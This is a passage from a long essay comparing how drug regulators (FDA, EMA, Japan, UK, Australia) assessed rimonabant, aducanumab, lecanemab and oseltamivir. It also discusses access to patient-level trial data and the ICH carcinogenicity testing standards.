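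The reviewers doubted that the trials had captured all the harm even among their participants. Roughly half left early, and nobody followed them systematically afterwards, although the drug has a half-life of about 16 days. According to MDedge, the FDA's Amy Egan told the advisers that the high drop-out rate might have led the trials to understate the relative risk.

Sanofi's representative Richard Gural told the panel in reply that people with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts should not take the drug, according to CBS News. BioCentury's *Zimulti's central concerns* (2007) reported that both the FDA and the panel were uneasy about treating a condition outside psychiatry and neurology with a drug that acts mainly on a poorly understood target throughout the brain (Zimulti was the drug's proposed American name). The panel was especially uneasy because it expected wide use beyond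 the approved patients. It wanted safety data on more people over a longer time, and Sanofi then withdrew its application, according to Pink Sheet's *Rimonabant linked to depression, anxiety*.

### A disputed finding

The FDA caught something that the EMA had missed only if the suicide signal was real. Cohen, Kolodziej and Morningstar (2024), in *Seventeen years since rimonabant's downfall*, argue that it was not. All three have worked for Corbus Pharmaceuticals, which is developing a newer drug that blocks the same receptor, so they have an interest in the answer. But they reproduce the FDA's tables, and readers can check their arguments.

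They point out that suicide attempts were more common on placebo (seven) than on 20 mg (four). The excess lay in suicidal thoughts, which assessors had inferred afterwards from notes. In the RIO trials it appeared in Europe, where 0.98% of patients on 20 mg and none on placebo had such thoughts, but not in America, where the figures were 0.42% and 0.48%. The large smoking trial contributed 12 cases on 20 mg and none on 5 mg. The phase of that trial that the FDA analysed had no placebo group, so the FDA used the 5 mg patients as the comparison group, although Sanofi objected that 5 mg was an active dose.

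Cohen and colleagues also criticise the retrospective classification of suicidality. In 2012 the FDA replaced this kind of classification with a questionnaire that investigators use during a trial. The FDA gave the smoking-cessation drug varenicline its strongest warning in 2009 after a similar retrospective analysis, and removed it in 2016 after a trial that measured suicidality directly found no added risk.

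These are good reasons to distrust the precision of the FDA's number. With 28 cases in the obesity trials, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.9 to 4.8, which includes no effect. They are weaker reasons to conclude that the drug was safe. CRESCENDO, a later trial in heart disease, had enrolled 18,695 people when regulators ended it early in 2008. By then there had been four suicides on rimonabant and one on placebo, and nine suicide attempts on rimonabant and five on placebo. These numbers are also small, but they too are higher on rimonabant, and they come from different patients.

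Reports from ordinary use also grew. Cohen and colleagues stress that the FDA's briefing listed only nine reports of suicidal thoughts among 78,610 people prescribed the drug by December 2006. Pink Sheet reported a later count, for the United Kingdom alone, of 48 such cases and one suicide since June 2006. Spontaneous reports are weak evidence of cause, and publicity can increase their number, but the earlier total was not reliable evidence that the risk was low.

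The case against the suicide finding also doesn't affect the depression and anxiety figures, which never depended on the Columbia group. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the adverse events of rimonabant treatment* found that psychiatric side effects bad enough to stop treatment were 2.35 times as common on 20 mg as on placebo. Monlunabant, a newer drug of the same class, caused more psychiatric side effects as the dose rose in a trial of 242 adults in Canada, according to Springer Medicine.

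Both agencies therefore knew that depression roughly doubled, but only the FDA had a finding on suicidality. According to Cohen and colleagues, the EMA's 2006 review of largely the same trials had seen no difference in suicidal thoughts between the drug and placebo. If the signal was real, the FDA found a harm that the EMA had overlooked, by asking for a fresh reading of the case records. If it was noise, the FDA was still right to be cautious because of the depression, which both agencies knew about.

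### Why the EU suspended rimonabant

On 19 July 2007, five weeks after the American vote, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2007) recommended that nobody with major depression or on antidepressants should take rimonabant. Until then the label had only warned against it. The EMA's *Procedural steps taken and scientific information after the authorisation* (2009) explains that the side effects were similar in pattern to those seen at approval, but that doctors were giving the drug to people with a history of psychiatric illness, and too often together with antidepressants. The timing suggests that the American vote put pressure on the EMA, though the agency's record of the change does not mention it.

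Stronger warnings over the next year did not work well enough. By March 2008 the rate of reported depressive disorders had risen to 24 per 10,000 treated patients, from 13 in the first year of sales. In STRADIVARIUS, a trial in patients with heart disease whose results came out in April, 43.4% of those on rimonabant had a psychiatric side effect, compared with 28.4% on placebo. In May the EMA added to the label that depression could appear in people with no risk factor except obesity. The agency's committee recommended suspension at its meeting of 20–23 October 2008, and the authorisation ended on 16 January 2009.

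The European Medicines Agency explained its reasons in the *Assessment Report for Acomplia* (2009). The committee put the risk of psychiatric disorders at 1.5 to 2 times that on placebo and observed that this ratio might not have risen since approval. But the number of people it applied to had changed. For example, the ratio in the STRADIVARIUS trial was only about 1.5, but because psychiatric problems were already common in these patients, it meant 15 additional cases for every 100 people treated.

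The drug's benefit was also smaller than in the trials, because patients in ordinary practice stopped taking it much sooner and so lost less weight. The committee had no evidence that it prevented heart disease. Between 6% and 20% of users were still taking antidepressants. In trials under way, six more people had killed themselves, five of them on rimonabant. The committee could not identify which patients were most at risk or most likely to benefit, so further warnings could not make the benefits outweigh the risks.

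The decisive facts thus came from prescription surveys, doctors' reports and new trials, none of which were in the 2006 application. The EMA had wrongly predicted that warnings would keep vulnerable people off the drug. The FDA had tested much the same assumption against American prescription records before any approval. That test was probably the most useful thing it did, and it did not depend on the disputed odds ratio. Americans could get rimonabant only in trials, while patients in the 18 EU countries where Sanofi sold it kept receiving it for 16 months after the American vote.

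### Aducanumab: two trials with opposite results

The dispute over the Alzheimer's antibodies began with less settled evidence. The antibodies aducanumab and lecanemab clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients receive them by regular infusion. Both can cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are areas of swelling or small bleeds visible on brain scans. Most cases cause no symptoms, but a few are serious or fatal. The risk is highest in people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant.

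The American company Biogen tested aducanumab in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. In March 2019 it stopped both because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later that year, with more data, Biogen announced that EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and daily function. In ENGAGE the high-dose group had declined about 2% faster than the placebo group. Around 35% of high-dose patients had brain swelling on their scans, against about 3% on placebo, and roughly a quarter of those with swelling had symptoms.

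Both results were in the file, and every agency knew they conflicted. The FDA's reviewers disagreed, with its clinical staff inclined to trust EMERGE and its statistician unconvinced. In November 2020, ten of the agency's 11 outside advisers voted against accepting EMERGE as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab by a different route, accelerated approval, which accepts an effect on a surrogate (a laboratory measure or scan result that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients). The FDA chose the clearing of amyloid as the surrogate without asking its advisers whether it was a suitable one, and three of them resigned.

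In December 2021 the EMA recommended refusing aducanumab. It accepted that the drug removed amyloid but said that nobody had established a link between this and clinical improvement, that the main trials conflicted, and that doctors might not be able to monitor and manage the swelling and bleeding in practice. Japan's expert committee put off a decision the same month and asked for more data. Biogen asked the EMA to re-examine its opinion, then withdrew the European application in April 2022. In January 2024 it announced that it would stop selling the drug.

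### Lecanemab: five authorities and one trial

Lecanemab, from the Japanese company Eisai and its partner Biogen, was a cleaner test. Its pivotal trial, Clarity AD, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months. Scores on the same 18-point scale worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% on placebo, and bleeding in 17.3% on lecanemab and 9.0% on placebo. Swelling affected about 5% of treated patients without the ApoE4 variant, 11% of those with one copy and 33% of those with two.

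The authorities did not dispute these numbers. They did reach different decisions, and two of them changed their minds.

| Date | Authority | Medicine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | United States | Aducanumab | Accelerated approval, on the clearing of amyloid |
| December 2021 | European Union | Aducanumab | EMA recommends refusal; Biogen withdraws in April 2022 during re-examination |
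| December 2021 | Japan | Aducanumab | Expert committee defers a decision and asks for more data |
| January 2023 | United States | Lecanemab | Accelerated approval, on the clearing of amyloid |
| July 2023 | United States | Lecanemab | Full approval after Clarity AD |
| September 2023 | Japan | Lecanemab | Approval |
| July 2024 | European Union | Lecanemab | EMA recommends refusal |
| August 2024 | United Kingdom | Lecanemab | Authorisation, except for people with two copies of ApoE4 |
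| October 2024 | Australia | Lecanemab | Refusal |
| November 2024 | European Union | Lecanemab | EMA recommends authorisation on re-examination, except for people with two copies |
| March 2025 | Australia | Lecanemab | Refusal confirmed on review |
| April 2025 | European Union | Lecanemab | European Commission authorises it |
| September 2025 | Australia | Lecanemab | Registration, except for people with two copies |

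The United Kingdom and Australia never authorised aducanumab.

The FDA concluded that Clarity AD confirmed the drug's benefit to patients, and its advisers agreed by six votes to none. The agency addressed the risk with its strongest form of warning and advised doctors to test for ApoE4, but it left people with two copies eligible. Japan also approved the drug without excluding them, and it required Eisai to collect safety data on the patients treated after launch.

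The EMA at first recommended against approval, because it judged the effect too small to counterbalance serious swelling and bleeding. It had reasonable grounds, since some clinicians think a patient or family would not notice a difference of less than about one point on the scale, and Clarity AD found less than half of that. Defenders of the drug answer that a 27% slowing may add up over several years, which an 18-month trial cannot confirm or rule out.

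The British regulator excluded the group at highest risk, and the EMA did the same four months after its refusal. Among the 1,521 trial participants with one or no copy of ApoE4, the difference from placebo was 0.53 points and swelling fell to 8.9% of treated patients. Excluding about one participant in seven made the benefit look slightly larger and the harm clearly smaller. EU law allows a re-examination to use only the scientific data that the committee had when it gave its first opinion, so the reversal must have come from assessing the same evidence for a narrower group of patients, not from a new trial or safety report.

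The Australian regulator told Eisai in 2024 that lecanemab's benefit did not outweigh its risks, and repeated this in March 2025. Six months later it registered the drug for much the same group of patients as in the United Kingdom and the EU.

### Catching an error, drawing a line, applying a law

Most of the disagreements between agencies over these three drugs were not cases of one regulator checking another. To tell the cases apart, suppose that each agency told the other everything it knew. If one would then have to change its account of the facts, the other has caught an error or omission. If both would agree on the facts and still decide differently, they have set different thresholds for an acceptable balance of benefit and risk. If they would agree on that balance too, but their statutes require them to answer different questions, the difference is one of law.

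| | A finding only one agency made | A different threshold | A different law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimonabant | The FDA's count of suicidal events (disputed) and its prescription figures | Whether moderate weight loss justified a doubled risk of depression | Little role |
| Aducanumab | None | How far to trust one good trial when its twin failed | American accelerated approval on a surrogate |
| Lecanemab | None | Whether 0.45 points justified the swelling and bleeding, and in whom | Little role in the final decisions |

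Aducanumab is the clearest case of different laws leading to different decisions, though the law does not fully explain the difference. The EU has its own conditional authorisation for medicines with incomplete evidence, but the EMA must still find that the benefits outweigh the risks on the data available. The FDA could accept uncertainty about the benefit if reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict it. That was still a judgement, and the FDA's own statistician and advisers would probably have judged it differently.

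A difference in how much risk two agencies tolerate can be hard to separate from a factual error by one of them. When the EMA accepted rimonabant in 2006, it appeared to tolerate more risk than the FDA would. But its decision rested partly on a factual prediction, that doctors would heed the warnings, which turned out to be wrong. An agency that judges a harm acceptable may be relying on several such unchecked predictions, and a stricter second agency can protect patients when they are wrong, even if it has found nothing new.

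A stricter attitude is not always better. If lecanemab's benefit does grow over the years, the refusals made European and Australian patients lose time they could not recover. American caution about rimonabant looks like a success partly because later evidence went against the drug.

### What a split verdict can test

These cases can be read as reassuring about the common dossier. Regulators who received largely the same evidence on rimonabant reached opposite conclusions, and five authorities that weighed one trial of lecanemab did not all follow the first approval. The EMA refused both Alzheimer's drugs after the FDA had approved them, despite strong demand from patients. The high agreement rates between the two agencies evidently do not mean that one simply follows the other. The FDA's work on rimonabant suggests that regulators can also analyse the evidence independently, since the agency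 sent Sanofi back to the original records to answer a question the trials were not designed to answer.

On the second reading, all of this is true but probably doesn't matter for the problem of hidden faults. Every one of these disputes was about something the dossier disclosed. Depression was in Sanofi's tables, ENGAGE's failure was in Biogen's, and the scans in Clarity AD showed the swelling. The disagreement about rimonabant shows that agencies can respond independently to visible defects, but not how many defects a dossier hides from every agency, as in the earlier example of five regulators. If a trial site in Clarity AD had invented its patients, the FDA and the EMA could have disagreed just as sharply about the difference of 0.45 points, even though that number would have been false.

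The trial data can only partly settle one suspicion about Clarity AD. Patients who develop brain swelling may learn from their scans that they are on the drug, and they or their carers may then report a little more optimistically. Every authority could foresee this. Analyses that leave out assessments made after swelling appeared give similar results, which is somewhat reassuring, but they don't account for patients who guessed their treatment in other ways. A separate trial that concealed the treatment better might help, but a sixth review of Clarity AD would not.

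The second reading seems right about the limits of the evidence, but the first still holds. Independent verdicts are valuable when a harm is already known and regulators must decide whether to tolerate it, which is a large part of their work. They are poor evidence that anyone would notice a false result. Of the three drugs, only rimonabant shows an agency looking beyond the sponsor's tables, and the Columbia reclassification was possible only because doctors had made notes and Sanofi supplied the records. Whether regulators could do the same with an ordinary application depends on how much of the underlying data they receive and whether they examine it.

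## Oseltamivir and how much of the data each agency reads

Oseltamivir is an influenza drug that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. It blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme the virus needs to spread from one cell to the next. The FDA approved it in 1999 and the European Union in 2002. Roche had to state on the American label that the drug had not been shown to prevent complications of influenza, such as pneumonia, but could claim on the European label that it did prevent them. Both agencies were judging the same programme of trials, but they had received different amounts of material about it.

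### Ten trials and two labels

Roche ran ten placebo-controlled treatment trials in the late 1990s, before the United States approved oseltamivir. Only two of them appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Doctors learned of the other eight mainly from a 2003 article in which Kaiser and colleagues, with Roche's support, combined all ten. *Recent Advances in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Influenza Pneumonia* reports that, among patients with confirmed influenza, 4.6% of those taking oseltamivir and 10.3% of those taking placebo had a chest complication that needed antibiotics.

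The FDA had reviewed these trials and did not accept the claim. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) reports that the agency made Roche state on the label that the benefit was unproven, and in 2000 cited the company for promotion that suggested otherwise. In Europe, Roche applied in May 1999, withdrew a year later when the assessment was almost finished, and applied again in 2001 with added claims for children and for prevention. These dates come from *The Story of Influenza Antivirals*, a Trust the Evidence blog series by researchers who later reviewed the drug. The product information that the EMA eventually agreed included a significant reduction in complications (P = 0.001), as Gøtzsche (2011) points out in *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*.

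Jefferson and Doshi (2014) write in *Multisystem failure* that the FDA had the full clinical study reports, while the EMA had only parts of them. The EMA had no full report for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for one. The FDA, however, chose not to review the largest trial of oseltamivir when it considered the drug for approval, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

### What governments bought

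Governments stockpiled oseltamivir, a drug with modest benefits, because they feared an influenza pandemic. By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth. The British health department spent almost £424 million on about 40 million doses, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Colombia bought more than a million doses in 2009 for about $16 million, and *Lack of transparency in clinical trials* reports that most of them expired unused.

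Stockpiling the drug could make sense even if the stock was never used, but only if the drug prevented serious illness. Doshi and colleagues trace most of the official claims that it did to the 2003 article. In its pandemic plan, the US health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and deaths. The FDA is part of that department, and its label for the drug contradicted the claim about complications. But Doshi and colleagues found no sign that the FDA had ever challenged the plan, and its doubts did not change policy even in the US.

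### Four years to obtain the reports

Researchers from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical studies, were the first outsiders to work through the evidence. Their 2006 review had relied on the 2003 article. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that most of the trials behind that article were unpublished, so the team asked Roche for the data.

Roche first answered that another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have barred the reviewers from disclosing even the agreement's existence, and they declined to sign. On 8 December 2009 Roche promised in the *BMJ* to release full study reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It sent about 3,200 pages, covering only some sections of the reports. Over the next year and a half the company questioned the reviewers' independence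 and asked for their analysis plan, and in April 2011 it told them they had all the detail they needed.

The team also asked the EMA, which had begun releasing study reports on request in 2010. The team received tens of thousands of pages in 2011, but these too were incomplete. The French drug bulletin Prescrire reports that the EMA refused to ask Roche for the rest and that the team complained to the European Ombudsman. In 2013 Roche released 77 reports on 82 trials.

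Study reports contain much that journal articles leave out. According to *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, German assessors compared the two for a set of drug evaluations and found that study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items they needed, while journal articles did so for 46%. For oseltamivir, the Cochrane team found serious side effects in trials whose published articles had mentioned none.

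*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) drew on 107 study reports for oseltamivir and a related drug, zanamivir. The reports ran to more than 160,000 pages, according to the James Lind Library. The formal analysis included 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants.

| Adults treated with oseltamivir | Difference from placebo |
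|---|---|
| Time to first relief of symptoms | 16.8 hours shorter (6.3 days instead of 7) |
| Admission to hospital | No significant difference |
| Complications that were serious or led the patient to leave the trial | No significant difference |
| Pneumonia, as patients reported it and without an X-ray | One case fewer per 100 patients |
| Pneumonia, in the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form | No significant difference |
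| Nausea | One case more per 28 patients |
| Vomiting | One case more per 22 patients |

None of the trials had defined pneumonia or any other complication, so Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the treatment trials could not settle whether oseltamivir prevents complications. The FDA had put a similar statement on the drug's label 15 years earlier.

### Which patients to count

Roche objected that the reviewers had ignored better data. Its American subsidiary, Genentech, stated in *Response to Cochrane's Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* that it had offered Cochrane patient-level data and that these data allow more precise estimates than the trial totals the reviewers had used.

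Dobson, Whitley, Pocock and Monto published an analysis of that kind in *The Lancet* in 2015, with funding from Roche. They combined patient-level data from nine trials and found that, among patients with confirmed influenza, oseltamivir relieved symptoms about 25 hours sooner. Chest complications that needed antibiotics fell from 8.7% to 4.9%, and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%. Hernán and a colleague had earlier analysed 11 trials and found 37% fewer chest complications.

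Dobson and colleagues differed from Cochrane mainly over which patients to count, and their use of patient-level data explains little of the disagreement. When they counted everyone who had entered the trials, infected or not, symptom relief came 17.8 hours sooner with oseltamivir than with placebo, an hour away from Cochrane's figure.

The trials enrolled people with influenza-like symptoms, and laboratory tests established only later who had the virus. Roche's side analysed only the infected patients, because an antiviral drug should work only in them. Cochrane analysed everyone, because most doctors prescribe on symptoms and cannot wait for a test. It also had a statistical reason. The laboratories identified infection partly by a fourfold rise in antibodies, and 5% fewer patients had such a rise on oseltamivir than on placebo. If the drug dampens the antibody response, some infected patients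 who took it would be missing from the infected group, and the comparison would no longer be between randomly assigned groups. It is hard to know which way this would push the result. A 5% gap could hardly explain the whole difference in complications, but it might matter for hospital admissions, where a few patients can change the result.

Re-analysis cannot make the trials larger. Michiels, Van Puyenbroeck and colleagues had already noted in *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors for the Prevention and Treatment of Seasonal Influenza* (2013) that companies did not design the trials to detect effects on serious complications. If 1% of untreated patients went to hospital and the drug halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly as many people in total as in all 20 oseltamivir trials combined.

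Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. By 2016 both sides accepted that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day in otherwise healthy adults, according to *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. That article found consistent signs of fewer deaths among severely ill patients in observational studies, but no randomised trials to confirm them. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2023) combined study reports with newer trials and found no clear effect on first admissions. The estimated risk was 0.77 times that of the comparison group, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.27. Its patients were in their mid-forties on average and few went to hospital, so it could have missed a benefit for frail people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention kept recommending the drug after the Cochrane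 review, according to a timeline by CEBM, Oxford's centre for evidence-based medicine. The World Health Organization's 2024 guideline suggests oseltamivir for severe influenza, on weak evidence, and advises against it in milder illness.

Japan had another source of evidence, because by March 2007 about three-quarters of the world's oseltamivir patients were Japanese. That month, after two reports of teenagers who fell while behaving abnormally on the drug, the health ministry advised doctors not to give it to anyone aged 10 to 19. According to *Oseltamivir Prescription and Regulatory Actions Vis-à-Vis Abnormal Behavior Risk in Japan*, no other regulator had gone as far. The ministry acted as a precaution, without proof that the drug was to blame. The Cochrane team later found that psychiatric events rose with the dose in the two pivotal trials, which gave the concern some support, but influenza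 itself can cause delirium in the young. The ministry lifted the restriction in 2018.

### Two readings of the same influenza trials

To explain why the two agencies labelled Tamiflu differently, Mulinari and Davis (2017), in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*, studied zanamivir, sold by the British company Glaxo Wellcome as Relenza. They chose it because it was the first drug in the class, its American and European labels differed in the same way as Tamiflu's, and Swedish law gave them access to the files of Sweden's Medical Products Agency, which had assessed Relenza on behalf of the other EU countries.

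Three pivotal trials gave these results in patients with confirmed influenza:

| Trial | Symptoms ended sooner by | Complications on Relenza | Complications on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere | 1.5 days | 24% | 30% |
| Europe | 2.5 days | 24% | 33% |
| North America | 1.0 day (not significant) | 15% | 22% |

Glaxo Wellcome wanted to pool the trials, which would have obscured the weak North American result by producing a statistically significant average benefit of 1.5 days. The FDA refused. Its statistician, Michael Elashoff, ran his own analysis and found that the drug's effect differed between trials by more than chance would explain. He also found that patients in North America had used almost twice as much paracetamol and cough medicine as those in Europe, which probably explained the difference because it left the drug less to improve. The medical reviewer, Barbara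 Styrt, read the forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress and found that the trials had recorded complications differently.

In Sweden, one clinician assessed the trials, largely from the company's summary tables. The agency did not normally re-analyse data, and told Mulinari and Davis in 2016 that it still did not. The assessor sent the company 42 questions and asked for an in-depth analysis of the North American trial. Glaxo Wellcome replied with a list of favourable secondary results and suggested that people in different cultures report symptoms differently. She considered the point resolved without new data. The FDA had received the same list and rejected it, because a company that tests many outcomes will find some significant ones by chance.

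The first Swedish label suggested a stronger effect in elderly people, based on a few dozen patients, but a later trial in this group found no benefit. In 2001 the European label was updated to include the pooled results, among them a fall in complications from 29% to 22%.

Mulinari and Davis judge the FDA's label more accurate, and they seem right about the duration of symptoms. Their case is weaker for complications, where the differences were 6, 9 and 7 percentage points, all in the drug's favour, so the pooled figure was not an obvious distortion. Styrt objected to what the figure measured, because it counted a sore throat alongside respiratory failure. The Cochrane review later found fewer cases of bronchitis on zanamivir and no effect on pneumonia, which partly supports each side.

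The FDA's greater effort did not make it stricter in every respect. It approved Relenza although its outside advisers had voted 13–4 against recommending approval. Both agencies also agreed with the company that the analysis should count patients with confirmed influenza, a question that later divided Cochrane and Roche. Elashoff dissented because over 70% of the trial patients had influenza, but probably fewer than 20% of those who would receive prescriptions did. The agencies' choice soon had consequences in Sweden. The Swedish agency complained that an advertisement promising 1 to 2.5 days' faster recovery was misleading, but the company won because the agency had approved those figures for the label.

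This happened even though the FDA's and the EMA's statistical guidance both drew on ICH's 1998 guideline. The EMA's guidance warned against pooling trials after the fact to reconcile a failed trial with a successful one.

Mulinari and Davis studied one drug and one national agency, but the difference in method extends beyond that case. The FDA has long received individual patients' records and routinely redoes the sponsor's main analyses. The PMDA has required electronic patient-level data with applications for new drugs since April 2020. According to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, companies applying in Europe still send clinical summaries or PDF listings of individual patients. Assessors can read these listings but cannot easily calculate anything from them.

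### What a re-analysis can find

With patient-level data, a regulator can test whether a result holds under a different method, as Elashoff did. But some errors arise earlier, when someone turns what happened to a patient into a line of data, and a reviewer can find them only in the original case records.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows both how much such work can find and how uncertain its findings can be. The EMA had asked the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, for a trial of its heart risks, called RECORD. The company reported that 14.5% of patients on rosiglitazone and 14.4% of those on other treatments had the main outcome, and the EMA accepted the finding. The FDA's Thomas Marciniak then read 549 case reports, one of them 1,438 pages long. Gøtzsche, a critic of the industry, reports that Marciniak found many heart problems missing, with four omissions favouring rosiglitazone for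 every one that did not. He also reports that Marciniak calculated a raised risk of heart attack.

At the FDA's request, a team at Duke University reclassified the events in RECORD, and in 2013 it reached a result close to the company's original one. The FDA then lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Marciniak may have found real defects in how the company handled cases, but he was one reader with a hypothesis, and his count depended on judgement as much as the company's did.

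| Where the error lies | What a reviewer needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The calculation, as when a company pools trials that differ | The patient-level dataset |
| The classification, as when someone omits or miscodes an event | The original case reports |
| The entry, as when a doctor records something that did not happen | Hospital records, usually through an inspection |
| The design, as when a trial never defines pneumonia | A new trial |

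The dataset can show signs of the third kind of error, because invented figures are often too regular, but it cannot prove one. The main fault in the oseltamivir trials was of the fourth kind, so neither the FDA's early analysis nor later analyses with patient-level data could establish whether the drug prevents pneumonia. The FDA did learn from its closer reading that the evidence was inadequate, which is useful for a government to know before it spends a billion dollars.

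### Who else may read the reports

Outsiders can also re-analyse trials if agencies release the documents. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012) replied for the EMA and three national agencies in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, published alongside Doshi and colleagues' account in *PLoS Medicine*. They agreed that trial data are not commercial secrets. But they warned that independent analysts have their own motives, such as a career or an earlier position to defend, and that someone who reruns a dataset often enough will find something alarming. They pointed to published meta-analyses that later evidence had contradicted. They wanted outside analysts to publish a plan in advance and accept the same scrutiny as companies, which seems fair.

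In 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports in new applications without waiting for a request. It suspended publication in 2018, when Brexit forced it to leave London, and resumed in 2023. Health Canada began publishing such reports in 2019. The FDA released the study report for one drug in a pilot that it ended in 2020, although it does publish its own reviewers' assessments. The FDA therefore analyses the most data but publishes the fewest company reports, and researchers who want to check its work must often start from a report released by the EMA or Health Canada.

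The released files also offer some evidence of what each agency holds. Researchers asked the FDA, the EMA and Health Canada for documents on two hepatitis C drugs from the American company Gilead. For the 16 trials on which all three supplied a study report, the reports averaged 473 pages from the FDA, 464 from Health Canada and 179 from the EMA. The EMA may have released less than it had, but the gap is consistent with the oseltamivir case.

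### The European pilot

In 2022 the EMA began a pilot to test what it would gain from patient-level data. Companies and assessment teams volunteered, and the companies submitted electronic datasets with their applications. The assessment teams, EMA staff or outside contractors were to analyse the data. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the period to December 2023, by which time the pilot had included five procedures.

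Of the participants who answered a survey, 83% saw added value in having the data at submission, citing a better grasp of the dossier, fewer questions to the company and easier agreement among regulators on methods. Ninety-three per cent saw value in using the data to choose which trial sites to inspect. These are volunteers' opinions, and the report describes no application on which the data changed the decision. Companies with untidy data had little reason to take part, so the pilot probably received better files than a compulsory system would.

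Participants thought the analysis most useful for complex applications and for medicines whose benefits and risks were finely balanced. They also reported that European agencies have few people who know the data standards or can program and check the statistics. National agencies that were only commenting on an assessment also ran their own analyses, so the data in a single European application were analysed independently more than once.

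Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, reported to industry that the pilot had reached its target of ten procedures by June 2025, six of them full applications for new medicines. The EMA has extended the pilot until further notice and planned a follow-up report for the end of 2026. The agency intends to examine some datasets in more depth than others, and Psarelli expects the fullest statistical analysis for selected complex dossiers and for companies that do not cooperate.

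European law already lets the EMA demand patient-level data, but the agency seldom does. In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a reform of EU drug law that would make companies submit the data with every initial application. The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on the reform in December 2025. Before that agreement, Psarelli estimated that the new law would take effect in 2028 or later.

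### One format, one prepared dataset

Re-analysis on this scale depends on a common format. The companies in the pilot all used the standards of CDISC, a non-profit body whose formats the FDA and the PMDA also require. One standard, SDTM, arranges each trial's observations into uniform tables. Another, ADaM, covers the datasets that the sponsor derives from those tables for its statistical analysis, which already reflect decisions about which patients count as infected or when a symptom ended. A reviewer who knows the format can start work on a new trial within hours and reuse programs from the last one.

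But the sponsor prepares these datasets, and every agency receives the same ones. If the sponsor's staff code a heart attack as chest pain, statisticians in Washington, Tokyo and Amsterdam will all reproduce the company's result, and each may take the match as confirmation. The EMA's plans could make the agencies' analyses less independent. It is considering a shared library of statistical code for European agencies and wants to align its data requirements with those of other regulators. A mistake in a shared program would then affect every review that used it.

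The exchange still looks favourable for Europe, because an assessor who has only PDF listings cannot even detect arithmetic errors. The gain would be larger if agencies sometimes checked the sponsor's derived datasets against a sample of the original case reports, as Marciniak did for rosiglitazone. The inspections may matter even more, because an unusual pattern in the data can lead an inspector to a hospital whose records no company has prepared. However, even the best dataset contains only what the trial was designed to collect, and for many tests the agencies have decided that together in ICH guidelines.

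## Two shared test standards: cancer studies in mice and the 1,500-patient rule

Companies run the studies that the guidelines call for, so a test that a guideline leaves out is usually missing from every regulator's copy of the dossier. Two ICH guidelines illustrate the possible consequences. S1B, agreed in 1997, covers the animal studies that test whether a drug causes cancer. E1, agreed in 1994, covers how many people should take a drug before regulators approve it. Regulators argued for years about how much S1B's shorter test would miss, but simple arithmetic is enough to work out what E1 misses.

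### Two years with rats and mice

Cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a clinical trial is too short to show whether a drug causes it, and by the time doctors noticed extra tumours among patients it would be too late to protect them. For most drugs that people will take for six months or longer, companies therefore look for tumours in rodents, which live only two or three years. In the standard study, a laboratory gives separate groups of animals a low, medium or high dose for two years, leaves at least one group untreated, and then compares the tumours. A rat study needs 500 to 700 animals, according to *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, 2024), a commentary by industry scientists who worked on the guideline.

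Quicker tests on bacteria and cells can find genotoxic drugs, which damage DNA, but they miss carcinogens that work in other ways, such as by disturbing hormones or making cells divide faster. The long animal studies are the main safeguard against these non-genotoxic carcinogens.

By the late 1970s, regulators in North America, Western Europe and Japan were all asking for the same pair of lifetime studies, in rats and mice (Abraham and Ballinger, *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, 2012), so there was little to harmonise. ICH's *Testing for Carcinogenicity of Pharmaceuticals* (2022), which reprints the 1997 text, states that the aim was to see whether regulators could ask for less "without compromising human safety", given the cost of the studies and the number of animals used. Abraham and Ballinger, two social scientists at the University of Sussex, describe this more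 bluntly as lowering a standard that the regions already shared.

### The argument over the mouse

European regulators and the drug industry wanted to keep the rat study and drop the mouse study. They argued that mouse liver tumours, which many chemicals cause without damaging DNA, reveal little about the risk to people. Six surveys of past drug data partly supported them. Regulators had very rarely acted on mouse tumours alone, and compounds that caused cancer only in rats outnumbered those that did so only in mice by about two to one. That ratio favours the rat if only one study is required, but it also means that about a third of the compounds that caused tumours in a single species would have passed a rat study.

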